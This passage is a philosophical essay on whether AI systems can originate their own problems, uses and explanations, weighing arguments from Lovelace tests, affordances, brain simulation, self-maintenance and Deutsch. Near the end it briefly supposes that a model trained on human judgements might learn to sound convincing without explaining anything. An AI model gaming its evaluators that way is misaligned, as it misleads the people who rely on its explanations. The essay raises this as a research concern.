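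The disagreement depends on what counts as an explanation. Engineers can explain in general terms how a language model produces text, and if that is enough of an explanation, no model can pass the test. But they usually can't explain why a model made a particular suggestion, such as Claude's choice of √X in the work on the Riemann hypothesis. If the test requires that kind of explanation, current models may already pass.

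Either way, it is unfair to require that the designers be unable to explain the output, because explaining how someone reached an idea doesn't make it any less theirs. Simon explained in some detail how he came to ask about the Milwaukee playgrounds, and the question was still his. If an idea were original only when no one could explain its origin, people would stop being original once neuroscientists fully understood the brain, even though their brains would work just as before.

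Whether a question is a system's own depends more on where it came from than on whether its designers can explain it. Suppose a bus-planning system asks whether patients need to travel for blood tests. If its designers had told it to look for avoidable hospital trips, the question was theirs. If it noticed from the bookings that most passengers were going to the blood clinic, and worked out that a nurse could visit them instead, the question was the system's, even if its designers could follow every step. A machine could pass this test, whereas no observation could count against a test designed so that nothing passes.

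Riedl's Lovelace 2.0 test drops the original Lovelace Test's requirement that a machine's designers be unable to explain how it produced its output. Instead, a human judge asks for a type of work that meets certain constraints, such as a story in which aliens abduct a boy and a girl saves the world with the help of a talking cat. The judge adds constraints until the machine fails. A machine can do well on this test, but because the judge provides both the task and the success criterion, the test no longer measures whether a machine can originate a problem.

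### Uses that nobody can list

In *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022) argue from affordances, the opportunities and obstacles that an environment offers to someone with a goal. They claim that nobody can list all the uses of an object in advance, and that an algorithm can work only within a space of possibilities fixed in advance. They conclude that an algorithm can't discover a truly new use. They also think that goals, actions and affordances shape one another, so a system that can't find new affordances can't choose its own goals either.

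The premise about lists is plausible. A screwdriver tightens screws, but it can also open a tin of paint, wedge a door or scrape putty off a window. An engine block can serve as the chassis of a tractor, hold wine bottles in its cylinders or crack coconuts on its corners. We can't deduce each use from the others, because each may depend on different properties of the object. Someone who uses the block as a paperweight, for example, needs only its weight and can ignore its corners.

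The premise about fixed spaces fits the planning programs that Roli and colleagues describe. Such a program can work out that an engine block can crack a coconut only if its designers supply the facts that the block has hard, sharp corners and that coconuts are breakable, along with a rule that such corners break breakable things. Some learning systems have a similar weakness. AdA could not use one object to move another in a test, after hardly ever needing to do so during training.

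The premise is much less convincing for a system that writes programs in a general-purpose language and learns from the results. The language has a fixed set of basic operations, but its programs can do anything a computer can do, including define a new property. A robot could write a program that combines camera images and gripper readings to estimate how well an object would break a shell. It could then try several objects and correct the program, even if no designer had thought of that property.

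Roli and colleagues anticipate part of this reply, saying that the algorithm and its training still implicitly define a learning system's categories, and that designers choose the function it tries to maximise. But "implicitly" can cover almost anything, since the laws of physics implicitly define every use of a screwdriver in the same sense. One could also say that the simulated island's code implicitly defined the effect of throwing a block in mid-jump, but nobody had listed that effect, and the agents found it by trying things.

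The lack of a complete list also doesn't put any particular use out of reach. No finite list contains every whole number, but a program that keeps adding one will eventually reach any given whole number. Similarly, a program could print every possible string of letters and spaces in order of length, and "crack a coconut" would appear among the strings of 15 characters. About 3 × 10²¹ strings have that length, and nearly all of them are nonsense, so this would be a hopeless way to look for uses. The hard part is recognising a good use, which takes knowledge and experiment.

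Roli and colleagues think a robot would fail at this too. They imagine one that has to open a coconut with only an engine block to help. It might bump into the block and find it hard and sharp, but it would have no reason to think this mattered. If success depended on several such discoveries, the robot could not tell whether it was getting closer, and it would open the coconut only by luck.

Suppose the task takes three steps, with 100 possible moves at each. A robot that gets no feedback until the coconut opens may have to try a million sequences. If it can recognise a useful result at each step, it needs at most 300 moves. So the argument depends on whether a robot can recognise progress before it succeeds. POET's walkers reached difficult courses by way of easier ones, and an agent can also reward itself for surprise or learning progress. A robot controlled by a language model would also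 start with the information that hard edges break shells.

Researchers could test the prediction in the coconut example, but they would need a different object, because published text now describes cracking coconuts on an engine block. They could build an object with an unfamiliar combination of properties, give a robot a goal that requires several of them, and see whether it finds a use that the makers had not foreseen. Repeated success would count against the premise about fixed spaces. *World Models and Predictive Coding for Cognitive and Developmental Robotics* (2023) treats affordances as something robots must learn for themselves, and describes extracting meaningful objects from raw sensor readings as a challenge, not an impossibility.

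### The reply from the brain

The human brain is a physical object that finds new uses for things and poses new problems. If a computer could simulate a person's brain, body and surroundings accurately enough to reproduce what the person would say, it would propose the same problems as the person. Anyone who argues that no algorithm can set its own problems must deny either that such a simulation is possible or that its proposals would count as setting problems.

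Roli and colleagues conclude that organisms are not Turing machines, the mathematical model of a general-purpose computer, and that no computer could compute all of an organism's behaviour. Their argument therefore leaves open that brains can set their own problems, but it commits them to a strong claim about brains. They support this claim partly by arguing that organisms find new uses for things and algorithms can't, which is the point in dispute.

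They also compare their conclusion to Gödel's incompleteness theorem, under which any consistent formal system able to express arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved. In their view, every formal model of an organism similarly leaves out some behaviour. They accept that one can always extend the model to include that behaviour, but think something else will then be missing. This might show that no finished model covers everything an organism could do, but it would not show that some behaviour is beyond every model, or that a program could not keep extending its own model.

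*Naturalizing relevance realization* (Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues, 2024) raises two further objections: physical processes generally don't move in discrete steps as a computer does, and simulating a process is different from being that process.

Turing had already considered the objection that digital computers work in discrete steps. He imagined a machine that works with continuous quantities and gives only an approximate value for π. A digital computer couldn't predict this machine's exact answer, but it could imitate the machine by choosing among 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16 with suitable probabilities. Similarly, a simulated brain would only have to ask questions of the same quality as a particular person's, not predict the exact question that person will ask tomorrow.

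A valid proof written by a simulated mathematician is a real proof, and a scientist can take up a question no matter what kind of system proposed it. The distinction between simulating and being still matters for some things, since a simulated storm produces no actual rain.

The reply assumes that computers can simulate the relevant physics, so it would fail if brains were found to rely on an uncomputable process. It also doesn't show that anyone could build such a simulation. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, makes a similar distinction about a book by Landgrebe and Smith, who argue that nobody can model the human brain well enough. He thinks they show only that this is impossible in practice with current mathematics, not that it is logically impossible. Even if some algorithm could set problems as people do, a language model might not be able to.

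### Goals and self-maintenance

Jaeger and colleagues base another argument on the origin of goals. A living cell makes and repairs its own parts, and each part depends on others. Enzymes, for example, drive reactions that help produce more enzymes. If this activity stops, the cell dies, so some things are good for it and others bad. In this sense even a bacterium that swims towards sugar and away from poison has goals of its own, though it isn't aware of them. *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (Jaeger, 2023) had already distinguished living things from algorithms by their self-manufacture.

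Before anyone can solve a problem, they have to decide which features of the situation are relevant. Jaeger and colleagues next argue that this depends on having goals. An algorithm doesn't have to keep itself alive, they say, so nothing is good or bad for it, and it can therefore work only on problems that someone else has framed.

This conclusion combines a claim about having goals with a claim about producing good problems. People can judge from the results whether a program produces good problems. Whether it really has goals depends partly on what "goal" means, and observing its behaviour may never be enough to answer the question, because Jaeger and colleagues would regard even very successful behaviour as mimicry.

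Having goals in this sense is not enough to produce good problems, since a bacterium has such goals but formulates no questions. It may not be necessary either, because people often formulate problems about needs they don't share. A healthy transport planner can see that patients would be better off if a nurse came to them, and the problem matters to the patients whether or not it matters to the planner. Jaeger and colleagues could reply that the planner understands illness only because planners are living beings too. People may come to understand one another's needs that way, but an AI system might learn enough about those needs from complaints, medical records and conversations.

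Jaeger and colleagues also argue that a program can't narrow down what is relevant without first solving another problem of relevance, and so on without end. The answer is the same as for the regress of criteria. A system can rely on some judgements of relevance while it corrects others.

Roli and colleagues had similarly claimed that an AI system only reacts, because its inputs entirely determine its outputs and its own history contributes nothing. A reader in the forum discussion *Thoughts on paper How Organisms Come to Know the World* replied that this "history" just means memory, which a language model has in its weights and its context. The island agents support the reply, since their notes from earlier sessions changed what they could build.

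Rafiee and Sutton (2026), in *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, share the view that full autonomy requires goals rooted in an agent's own organisation, but they don't argue that machines can't have it. They distinguish whether an agent can evaluate its own behaviour from whether the criteria come from the agent itself. A system trained on human-labelled answers meets neither condition. A control system can measure how far it is from a target, but people set the target. An agent trained by reinforcement learning can judge a whole course of action by its later consequences, but the reward still comes from outside. Intrinsic rewards bring the criteria closer to being the agent's own, though Rafiee and Sutton think they still fall short of full autonomy.

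They also say that language models can't evaluate their own output without an outside signal. This seems too strong, because the island agent cancelled its own juggling record without anyone marking it wrong.

Rafiee and Sutton want researchers to build agents with more autonomy and ask what self-maintenance would mean for a machine. It might involve keeping a battery charged, protecting the hardware or preserving learned skills. A critic could object that the machine's designers would have imposed these needs, but people didn't choose to need food either.

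Researchers could test whether self-maintenance helps a system produce good problems. They could give one group of robots batteries to keep charged and parts to repair, and another group unlimited power and maintenance. Experts would then judge the questions the robots pursued, without being told which group each question came from. If good problems depend on having something at stake, the robots that maintain themselves should do better. But they might do worse, because a robot short of power may spend all its time looking for a charger.

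The argument from agency doesn't rule out the human brain, because the brain belongs to a living body. If a system with nothing at stake regularly formulated problems that experts wanted to take up, that would count against the claim that producing good problems requires having something at stake, but it wouldn't settle whether the system had goals of its own.

### Explanations that nobody can specify

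The physicist David Deutsch believes that machines could create explanations as people do. In his essay "Creative Blocks" (2012), he argues that artificial general intelligence must be possible because the laws of physics allow a general-purpose computer to imitate any physical object in as much detail as one likes, given enough time and memory. The reply from the brain relies on this premise. Deutsch says he proved it in the 1980s using quantum theory, while Jaeger and colleagues call it a conjecture and reject it.

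Deutsch thinks the difficulty lies in specifying what a program that creates explanations should do. Someone who orders a temperature converter can list correct outputs in advance, such as 20°C for 68°F. *David Deutsch on why we dont have AGI yet*, an online discussion of the essay, quotes his contrasting example of dark matter, the unseen material that astronomers infer from the motion of stars and galaxies. Anyone who listed acceptable explanations of dark matter would already have created them, so a program that later printed one would not have produced a new explanation.

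One can, however, specify a test without knowing what will pass it. The formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis, for example, was ready before Alpöge and Claude proved it in November 2026, and proof checkers could confirm the proof. Explanations are harder to check. A table that lists the measured speed of every star fits the data perfectly but explains nothing. Human judges could do better than a test of fit, since people can often recognise a good explanation that they would not have thought of. But a model trained on their judgements might learn to sound convincing without explaining anything.

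An ability also doesn't have to appear in the criterion that produces it. Natural selection favoured the ancestors who left more descendants, and it produced a species that can explain the motion of galaxies. Students also learn from old explanations, and some of them later create new ones. Deutsch's argument therefore shows that nobody can write down the new explanations a program should produce, but it doesn't show that training can't lead to a program that produces them.

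Deutsch puts more emphasis on freedom and motives in his later work. The introduction to his essay *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (Deutsch, 2019) calls it a plea to let such machines conjecture freely. In The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, he responds to a test for general intelligence proposed by OpenAI's Sam Altman. He says that human thinking is "primarily about choosing motivations" and that one recognises a general intelligence by its story, not by testing it like a piece of software.

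Evidence that brains rely on something no computer can imitate would undermine Deutsch's belief that machines could do all this. His doubts about training would weaken if an ordinary trained model noticed a problem that nobody had raised, guessed at an explanation, and criticised and tested the guess until scientists adopted it. Its logs would have to record why it took up the problem. Proving an old conjecture, however difficult, would not be enough, because somebody else had already seen the problem.
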